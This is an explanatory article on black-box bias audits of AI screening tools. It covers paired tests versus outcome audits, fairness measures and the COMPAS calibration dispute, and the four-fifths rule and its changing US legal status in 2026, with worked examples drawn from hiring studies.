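# Black-box output auditing: finding bias in AI systems from their outputs and by varying their inputs

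## What a black-box audit is and where the method comes from

A black-box audit examines an AI system using only its inputs and outputs. The auditor does not read the code, the training data or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its outputs. Regulators, journalists, academics and companies themselves do these audits. Many of them want to know whether a system that scores or selects people, such as job applicants or criminal defendants, disadvantages a particular group.

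*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) treats the system as a function A from a set of possible inputs X to a set of possible outputs Y. The auditor picks an input x, submits it and records A(x). The paper traces this approach to Moore's 1956 work on automata. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) similarly defines black-box access: the auditor can query a model on inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs "but nothing more". It compares this to crash-testing a car, where the tester learns what happens in a collision without inspecting each component.

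Cen and Alur think, with good reason, that auditors need at least to be able to query a model. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor who has seen only the data and the procedure cannot tell how the finished model behaves. Queries test the finished model directly. Whether auditors should get more than query access is a separate question, which depends on what they could learn from the model's internals.

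### One screener, two kinds of audit

A résumé screener is a program that takes in a résumé and returns either "interview" or "reject". In this example, an employer has run one on the résumés of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Sex is the protected attribute, a trait that decisions should not depend on, according to the law or the auditor. Race and age are other common protected attributes.

The auditor can do this in two ways. An outcome audit compares the outputs that people from different groups received, without changing any inputs. A paired test submits two inputs that are identical except for one attribute, such as the same résumé under the names Daniel and Danielle, and compares the outputs. The two methods measure different things, so a system can pass either one and fail the other.

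Suppose the screener ignores names and sex and interviews everyone except applicants with a gap of more than a year in their work history. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 100 of the men and 300 of the women have such a gap, then 90% of the men and 70% of the women get interviews. An outcome audit finds this difference of 20 percentage points. The paired test finds no difference, because changing Daniel to Danielle doesn't change the work history that determines the decision.

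The career gap is a proxy, an input that is not itself a protected attribute but carries information about one. A postcode can be a proxy for race. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs achieves little because the proxies remain. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, points out that deleting the attribute is easy, but that any sufficiently rich dataset probably contains other variables that track race or sex closely enough to sort people by them anyway.

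Suppose a different screener scores each résumé from 0 to 100, subtracts five points if the name is a woman's, and interviews anyone left with 60 or more. The women in this pool are better qualified. Before the deduction, 500 of the 1,000 women score at least 60, compared with 400 of the 1,000 men. But 100 of those women score from 60 to 64, so the deduction puts them below the cutoff. The employer interviews 400 men and 400 women, and an outcome audit finds identical rates of 40%. A paired test on the women's résumés finds that substituting a man's name changes 100 of the 1,000 decisions, all from "reject" to "interview".

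Social scientists would reserve the word "audit" for the paired test. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy explain in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that social scientists define an audit study as an experiment in which the researcher manipulates the variable of interest. People who study algorithms use the word for almost any empirical examination, including purely observational ones. The claim that a system "passed a bias audit" could therefore refer to either kind, and it helps to find out which.

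### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of one of these traits. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group much more than others, without sufficient justification.

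*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) cites two 2019 lawsuits by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that illustrate the difference between disparate impact and disparate treatment. In one, the EEOC alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test had a disparate impact on women. In the other, it alleged disparate treatment by a chain of adult shops, after staff at two branches told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs.

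The screener with the five-point deduction is an example of disparate treatment, like the shops, and the screener that rejects career gaps is an example of disparate impact, like the trucking test. Paired tests therefore mainly provide evidence about treatment, and outcome audits mainly provide evidence about impact. The deduction is disparate treatment whatever the employer's motive, because on Kline and colleagues' account it is enough that the decision depends on an applicant's perceived race or sex, whether out of dislike or a belief about average productivity.

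The match is loose, though. Courts have sometimes accepted a large statistical disparity as initial evidence of intentional discrimination, and Kline and colleagues think it is unclear whether statistics from fictitious applications would be enough to win a disparate-treatment case. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries cannot establish what the developers intended. An employer could adopt the career-gap rule to keep women out, and the paired test on names would still show no difference.

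An outcome audit also supplies only the first step of a disparate impact claim. Knappenberger (2026) describes the traditional sequence in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. To win, the plaintiff must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Selection rates can't show whether the employer has a good reason to care about career gaps.

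Some scholars have doubted whether an employer may legally act on what an outcome audit finds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because virtually all the promotions would have gone to white firefighters, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. These scholars took the ruling as a warning against correcting algorithms after the fact. Kim's narrower reading is more plausible. New Haven upset the expectations of identifiable people who had studied for the exam on the city's announced terms, whereas an employer who revises a screener for future applicants does not.

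Impact claims have since lost much of their official backing. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they "contemplate liability based on disparate effects alone". Knappenberger reported that the office would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Education Department dropped its own impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. None of this repeals Title VII, but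 an auditor who hopes to interest a federal agency will now probably find a paired test more useful than evidence of a gap in outcomes alone.

### From housing testers to invented applicants

Vecchione and colleagues trace paired testing to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination that no civil rights statute yet prohibited. In the 1970s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits, which demonstrated discrimination against Black tenants and homebuyers across the country. Labour economists later applied the method to hiring by sending matched pairs of people to job interviews.

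*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) lists the drawbacks of using live testers. Two people never match in everything an employer might notice, however long they train together. The testers also know what the study is about and may unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected result. And because testers are expensive, a study can afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can largely determine the findings.

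Their alternative was a correspondence study, a field experiment in which researchers send matched fictitious applications to real decision-makers. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending four invented résumés to each, two stronger and two weaker. Within each strength level, they randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé and a distinctively white name to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped the names that people did not associate with the intended race.

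Each kind of name appeared on half of the 4,870 résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. White-named applicants were therefore 50% more likely to get a callback, and Black-named applicants were about a third less likely, not "about 50% less likely" as Vecchione and colleagues write. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience. A better résumé also helped white-named applicants more, raising their callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79%, while the rate for Black-named applicants rose only from 6.19% to 6.70%.

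The results by advertisement are less well known but more useful to an auditor. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, nearly all of them by calling none of the applicants. The evidence of discrimination comes from the rest, of whom 111 favoured the white names and 46 the Black names. Because some employers favoured the Black names, a single employer's choice between two applicants proves very little.

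To find out which employers discriminate, Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US firms. They aimed for 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. Within 30 days, firms contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. This 2.1-point gap is not far below the 2004 gap in absolute terms, but it is only 9% of the Black contact rate because these firms responded to far more applicants overall.

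Discrimination varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected at most about one of those labels to be wrong. Some firms clearly favoured men and others women, but the average gap was close to zero, so a study that pooled all the employers would have reported no sex discrimination.

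Both experiments measured callbacks, a crude outcome, and used names as signals of race. A name can also convey other things, such as social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that class explained the callback gap they found, and Kline and colleagues could not detect any effect of the particular name beyond the race and sex it conveyed. The same concern applies to paired tests of language models, where auditors rely on names just as heavily.

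### When the decision-maker is software

Kline and colleagues doubted that screening algorithms explained the differences between the firms they studied, because the gaps varied little with which outside vendor ran a firm's hiring site. Several parts of an audit become easier, however, when the auditor does want to test the algorithm.

The most obvious advantage of auditing a program is that tests can be repeated quickly. Bertrand and Mullainathan could send résumés only as fast as newspapers printed suitable vacancies. Cen and Alur observe that auditing a firm's human recruiters directly would be no better, because somebody would have to assemble everyone involved in hiring and have them judge a stack of test applications, and people who know they are being watched can misreport whom they would hire. A program can process ten thousand résumés overnight, and it has no reputation to protect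 by misreporting its choices.

An auditor can also make the comparison exact by giving an AI screener the same application under two names. A recruiter would notice the repetition, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés, and Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs. Randomisation made the groups comparable on average, but no employer judged the same application under both names. If the AI screener carries nothing over from one query to the next and always gives the same output for the same input, any difference between the two outputs comes from the name.

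In those conditions an auditor can check a strict rule such as "the name must never matter" pair by pair, much as Le Merrer and colleagues formalise it. A single violation refutes the rule, but finding none does not prove that it holds, because there are far more possible inputs than an auditor can test. Chatbots are harder still to check because they may answer the same question differently each time.

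Testing software can also spare the auditor an ethical problem. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) says that classic audit studies waste innocent people's time without asking for their consent. Researchers have tolerated this because the evidence matters so much, but the tolerance has limits. When a Columbia business professor sent restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning to study customer service, two dozen owners sued. An auditor who has permission to query a screener deceives nobody. Deception becomes necessary again when the auditor has to pose as an ordinary user of a company's live platform.

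Sandvig and colleagues also noted that algorithm audits have a different target from the housing audits of the 1970s. The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, so individual landlords mattered little. An algorithm audit usually examines one company's product, so it is more like investigative journalism than a survey, and the company is likely to resist.

Black-box audits are convenient, but they cover only the software. Cen and Alur call their results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the system is used in the same version with the same settings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80% instead of the 99% it recommended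 for public safety. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default. Vecchione and colleagues, who recount the dispute, want auditors to test systems under actual rather than ideal conditions of use. By that standard, the ACLU had the stronger argument.

People who act on a tool's output can add bias that an audit of the tool alone would miss. Judges follow the recommendations of risk-assessment tools inconsistently, which can reintroduce biases that the tool itself lacks. A recruiter who receives a balanced shortlist from the imagined screener may still call only the men. Correspondence studies have always had this limitation, which Vecchione and colleagues call the "thin slice" problem. They cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies looked at job offers, and those 13 indicated substantial further discrimination after the callback.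 Cen and Alur note that New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, leaves open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision. An auditor who tests only the screener should make no claim about the employer's hiring.

An auditor first chooses a measure of bias and a threshold for concern, then examines any recorded outcomes, runs paired tests, and searches for proxies and unanticipated biases. The auditor works out how many cases and queries are needed before running any of this, and checks afterwards that the test itself did not produce the result. Access affects every step, because the company that owns the system often decides which queries are possible.

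## Choosing a measure of bias and a threshold

The simplest measures of bias compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable output, such as an interview or a loan. Suppose a screener has processed 650 applications from two groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| B | 250 | 90 | 36% |

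The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates: 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group: 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. Equal selection rates would give a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1.

Neither figure depends on whether the screener chose well. Even a perfectly accurate screener would produce a gap if a larger share of group A's applicants could do the job. Error rates take accuracy into account. The false positive rate is how often the system predicts an event for people to whom it doesn't happen. The false negative rate is how often the system predicts no event for people to whom it does happen. The auditor calculates both rates for each group and subtracts one group's rate from the other's.

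Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the person being assessed depends on what the system predicts. A false positive can keep a harmless defendant in jail when the system predicts crime, while a false negative denies a capable applicant the job when it predicts good job performance.

Calibration by group applies to systems that give scores. A score is calibrated by group if, among people with the same score, the predicted event happens equally often in every group. A stricter version also requires the score to match how often the event happens, so that in every group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% experience it.

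The last measure, the flip rate, comes from paired tests. It is the share of pairs that are discordant, meaning that their two members receive different decisions. For the screener that deducted five points from women's scores, the flip rate on the women's résumés was 100 in 1,000, or 10%. If 50 pairs had favoured the man's name and 50 the woman's, the flip rate would still be 10% but neither sex would lose out on average, so an auditor should report the number of flips in each direction.

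In the table below, TP, FP, TN and FN are a group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. S is the score, Y is the true outcome (1 if the event happened) and G is the group.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | True outcomes needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | rate of A − rate of B | Decisions and group membership | No |
| Impact ratio | rate of B / highest group rate | Decisions and group membership | No |
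| False positive rate gap | FP / (FP + TN) in A, minus the same in B | Decisions, groups and outcomes | Yes |
| False negative rate gap | FN / (FN + TP) in A, minus the same in B | Decisions, groups and outcomes | Yes |
| Calibration by group | P(Y=1 given S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 given S=s, G=B) for every s | Scores, groups and outcomes | Yes |
| Flip rate | discordant pairs / all pairs | Permission or ability to submit altered inputs | No |

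### When the record of outcomes is itself doubtful

Three of these measures need a reliable record of actual outcomes, and in hiring there usually isn't one. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it cannot count its false negatives. It has performance reviews for the people it hired, but if managers underrate women in those reviews, a screener that also underrates women will look accurate.

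Criminal records have a similar defect, because they show arrests and convictions, not offences. Suppose the police arrest members of one group twice as often for the same conduct. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would have no errors when checked against the official record, but it would still exaggerate that group's share of the crime. An auditor who relies on such a record should describe the result as a finding about arrests.

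Selection rates avoid this problem, which is one reason most audits of hiring tools use them. But an auditor can't tell from selection rates alone whether a screener is biased or is accurately screening groups that really differ.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over which measure to use concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and kept the calculation secret. The program's questions did not include one about race.

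Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined it from outside in *Machine Bias* (2016). They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched county records for new charges over the following two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The rates below come from the counts they published:

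| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, by the record | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with scores of 5 or more | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those with scores below 5 | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

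Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that these were the wrong rates to compare. A judge sees a score without knowing whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how often people with that score do. The last two rows of the table show that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing for both races. The researchers argued that the gap in error rates followed from the difference in base rates, the share of each group that reoffended.

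Both sides calculated their figures correctly but disagreed about which figures should be equal. It soon became clear that no tool could have satisfied everyone.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Imagine a risk tool that sorts people into only two classes, high and low. In each of two groups, 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people reoffend, so the tool is calibrated by group. Each group has 1,000 members, but group A has more people in the high-risk class:

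| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500, of whom 300 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Low risk | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Base rate | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 600 = 33% | 100 / 700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 100 / 400 = 25% | 150 / 300 = 50% |

This is the COMPAS pattern, and the invented tool produces it without any special rule for group A. More of group A's members fall in the high-risk class, including more of those who turn out to be harmless. Unequal base rates can therefore produce a gap in error rates even when the score means the same thing for everyone, which makes error-rate comparisons hard to interpret.

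Making the error rates equal breaks the calibration instead. Suppose a different tool has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, with the same base rates as before. In group A it flags 240 of the 400 people who reoffend and 120 of the 600 who don't, so 67% of its flags are correct. In group B it flags 180 of the 300 who reoffend and 140 of the 700 who don't, so 56% are correct. A judge who treated every flag alike would be too harsh on group B.

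Chouldechova put the conflict into one equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If p is a group's base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the two error rates, then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any system that gives yes-or-no predictions. If PPV is 60% and FNR is 25%, the false positive rate is 33% in a group with a base rate of 40% and 21% in a group with a base rate of 30%. A designer who insists on equal PPV can therefore equalise only one of the two error rates between groups with different base rates.

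Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version, which covers scores with any number of levels, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of the people who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't, with scores running from 0 to 1. Equal treatment in ProPublica's sense requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration in the strict sense means that the average score in a group equals its base rate p, so

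px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore (1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

If prediction is imperfect, we can rearrange this as y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their base rates differ. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. Calibration and equal error rates can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

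This does not excuse every gap in error rates. Better information would make the gaps smaller, and an auditor can fairly ask why the developer did not use it. A calibrated system can also discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by postcode alone and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. As in redlining, the bank still turns away creditworthy Black applicants because many of them live in postcodes where defaults are common.

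A group's false positive rate can fall without anyone being better off. If the police arrested 400 more harmless members of group A and the tool correctly put them all in the low-risk class, the group's false positive rate would fall from 33% (200 in 600) to 20% (200 in 1,000).

ProPublica's figures showed that the burden of COMPAS's mistakes fell mainly on Black defendants, which matters a great deal to a court deciding whether to use such a tool. They did not show that COMPAS scored equally risky people differently by race. Northpointe's figures showed that judges could interpret the scores in roughly the same way for both races, but they could not show that the scores used the available information fairly.

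### The four-fifths rule

A measure becomes a test only when the auditor decides how large a difference counts as bias. The most widely used threshold is the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted these guidelines jointly in 1978, according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

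The screener with selection rates of 50% for group A and 36% for group B fails the four-fifths rule because its ratio is 0.72. It would have passed, with a ratio of 0.80, if it had selected 100 members of group B instead of 90. Rejecting 20 more members of group A would also have raised the ratio to 0.80, by lowering that group's selection rate to 45%, but it would have helped nobody.

The agencies meant the 0.8 threshold as a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may mean little if the numbers are small. But the ratio had serious consequences for employers, because the guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it with a formal study showing that it relates to job performance. The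 Office of Legal Counsel counted between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements for such a study, depending on its type. The guidelines do not require a study where there is no adverse impact, so an employer just above 0.8 could generally avoid the work required of one just below.

No fixed ratio deserves that much weight, because the same ratio can describe very different situations:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Gap | Rejection rates |
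|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 5% | 0.80 | 1 point | 96% and 95% |
| 76% and 95% | 0.80 | 19 points | 24% and 5% |

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the difference is 10 people in the top row and 190 in the bottom row. In the bottom row, members of the less selected group are nearly five times as likely to be rejected. The rule can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Selection rates of 80% and 98% pass with a ratio of 0.82, although one group is ten times as likely to be rejected as the other. Rates of 0.7% and 1% give a ratio of 0.70 and fail, although the difference is three applicants in every thousand.

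A fixed limit on the gap, by contrast, can miss large relative differences when selection rates are low. A five-point limit would pass a screener that selected 5% of men and 1% of women, even though men were five times as likely to be selected. Auditors should report the selection rates along with the gap and the ratio, and choose a threshold that suits the usual selection rate.

The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that, because nearly every job requirement affects some group disproportionately, liability for disparities pressures employers to adjust their decisions by race until the figures look acceptable. The arithmetic of the 20 extra rejections shows that this incentive is real. That is a reason not to attach automatic consequences to a ratio, but an employer can calculate one and then look for the cause of a disparity without treating anybody differently by race.

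### The rule's legal standing in December 2026

The four-fifths rule has lost most of its federal support but seems to remain formally in place at the EEOC. That support began to weaken in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give low priority to disparate impact claims, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The Justice Department issued its opinion against the guidelines in June 2026.

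Several agencies had adopted the guidelines, so each has had to abandon them separately. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal government's own staff, removed references to them from its regulations, citing the June opinion in its announcement. The change took effect on 31 July, according to *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, a summary by the law firm NT Lakis. The firm expected little practical effect on private employers.

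The Labor Department had its own copy for federal contractors. *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, a final rule from the department's contract compliance office (OFCCP), eliminated that copy and other rules for contractors on 26 October 2026. When the department proposed the change, Satterwhite, writing for the consultancy DCI, noted that it would not affect the EEOC's version.

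The EEOC's version matters most to private employers, and the agency has split its withdrawal into two parts. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to withdraw the interpretive guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, through a final rule in November 2026. The guidelines would stay in force until that rule took effect in January 2027. Law360 reported that a proposed withdrawal had gone to the White House for review by October. No final rule appears to have been published by 5 December.

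The guidelines also require employers to keep data that allow an analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Losing this requirement may matter more to auditors than losing the ratio, because without such data nobody can calculate a group's selection rate. The EEOC intends to drop it too, but must first propose the change and take public comments. On 24 June 2026, the White House's regulatory office extended its approval of the recordkeeping requirement until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. The association advised federal contractors to treat their data collection duties as fully in effect.

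Withdrawing guidance does not change Title VII. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the employer required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test, neither significantly related to doing the job. Congress wrote such claims into the statute in 1991. A plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice "causes a disparate impact", but the statute sets no ratio for this. Private plaintiffs therefore never needed the four-fifths rule to sue, and can still sue if it is withdrawn.

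Employment lawyers broadly agree on this. Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the June opinion does not end private claims. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. National Law Review adds that state agencies can still enforce the law, and that employers may end up worse off in one respect, because the guidelines gave them an accepted method of proving that a selection procedure was justified. Once the EEOC withdraws that method, employers will still have to prove justification, and nobody knows whether courts will still find the old method persuasive.

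A court could still adopt the Justice Department's reading. Employers would then have to defend only practices with no plausible connection to the job, and far fewer claims would succeed. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view of the law's purpose in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows thinks the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and regards existing civil rights law as one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated screening. For now, the dispute does not extend to age, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left alone disparate impact claims under the separate age discrimination statute. An audit that finds a gap between older and younger applicants therefore has stronger legal support than one that finds a gap by race.

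### Fixing the choices before looking at outputs

An audit with five groups, four measures and three possible thresholds can produce 60 results. Some will probably look good and others bad, however biased the system is. A company or critic who chooses among them afterwards can present only the results that suit them. For the same defendants, COMPAS failed on ProPublica's measure and passed on Northpointe's. The auditor should therefore write down the measure, groups and threshold before seeing any outputs, and preferably leave a dated copy with somebody outside the audit.

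The auditor should choose a measure that fits the complaint. If applicants suspect that a screener marks down women's names, the auditor needs the flip rate, which is how often changing the name changes the decision, and the direction of those changes. If they suspect a rule about career gaps, the auditor needs selection rates. Error rates suit a complaint that a system flags innocent people, provided the record of who was innocent is reliable. When a complaint covers several of these, the auditor can use several measures but should name one as decisive.

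The auditor also has to specify which decision the measure covers. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance was not enough, because the workers had not identified which hiring practice caused it. Congress later reversed another part of the ruling but left that requirement in place, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes. An audit of a screener should therefore count the people who entered the screener and the people it passed, not the final workforce. If the screener gives scores, the plan should also state the cutoff. ProPublica used a cutoff of 5, and a cutoff of 8 would have changed every error rate.

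Choosing groups carelessly can hide a disparity. Suppose a screener considers 100 people in each of four groups and selects 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. Black and white applicants both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do men and women. Yet Black women are selected only two-thirds as often as white women. To catch this, an auditor has to list the combined groups in advance and make sure each will contain enough people.

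Very small groups can also make larger groups appear to fail, because the impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a screener selects four of the five members of one group, that group's rate is 80%, and a group of 400 with a rate of 50% gets a ratio of only 0.63. The plan should set a minimum group size and a rule for handling applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

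The threshold should reflect how much a mistake would harm the people involved. A difference of one percentage point between groups might justify more effort when it affects who stays in jail than when it affects who sees an advertisement. For the résumé screener, an employer that normally interviews about half its applicants could commit to investigating any group of at least 100 people whose selection rate is more than five percentage points below the highest group's, or whose impact ratio is below 0.8. It would count "interview" as the favourable output, compare men and women within each racial group as well as overall, and report all the rates even if no group met either condition. If the employer later noticed a large gap between applicants from two universities, it could report that as a lead to test on new applicants in the next audit.

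## Measuring disparities in recorded outcomes

The arithmetic of an outcome audit is simple. Most mistakes come from combining decisions that should stay separate, or from not knowing people's groups.

### The procedure

The auditor first defines the decision and the unit of analysis, which is the set of decisions that one selection rate covers. For a résumé screener, the decision might be "interview" or "reject", and the unit might be all the applications for one job. Someone who applies for five jobs appears in the record five times, so the auditor should also say whether a figure counts applications or people.

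Next, the auditor assigns each applicant to a group, usually based on what they wrote on a form, and calculates each group's selection rate. The screener in the earlier example selected 200 of 400 applicants from group A (50%) and 90 of 250 from group B (36%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.72.

Chance alone can produce a gap, so the auditor tests the difference, commonly with a two-sample z-test. If s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants and p is the selection rate of both groups combined, then

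z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)].

The test measures how surprising the observed gap would be if both groups had the same chance of selection. Here p is 290/650, or 0.446. The denominator is √[0.446 × 0.554 × (1/400 + 1/250)] = 0.040. This is the standard error, which measures how much the gap between groups of these sizes would typically vary by chance. So z = 0.14/0.040, or about 3.5.

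If the groups had equal chances, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time. Auditors conventionally call a result outside that range statistically significant. A value as extreme as 3.5 would occur about one time in 2,000.

Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on the size of the groups as well as the rates. If the screener had selected 20 of 40 from one group and 9 of 25 from the other, the impact ratio would still be 0.72, but z would be only 1.1, and chance could easily explain the gap. In a very large record, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Auditors therefore often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96.

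Expressing the gap as a number of people also helps. The screener selected 90 people from group B. At group A's rate, it would have selected 125, so the shortfall is 35 people.

The last step is to break the result down by job, location or period. This can reverse the conclusion, as it did in the largest study of this kind so far.

### Four million applications to pymetrics

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and one vendor, pymetrics, screened them all.

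Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend". For the average position, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants.

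The researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection. They did not see the employers' final decisions, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, far too many for recruiters to read them all.

Researchers at pymetrics had already published selection rates for all positions combined and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under American employment law. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold.

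The researchers then tested each position separately, because adverse impact is assessed job by job under US guidelines. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
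| Positions showing adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Shortfall in recommendations at those positions | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test, not of all 1,746. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Without the correction, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

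A tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications, probably in part because positions with many applicants supply enough data for a gap to reach statistical significance. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but this is the share of their applications. The share of applicants was 31%.

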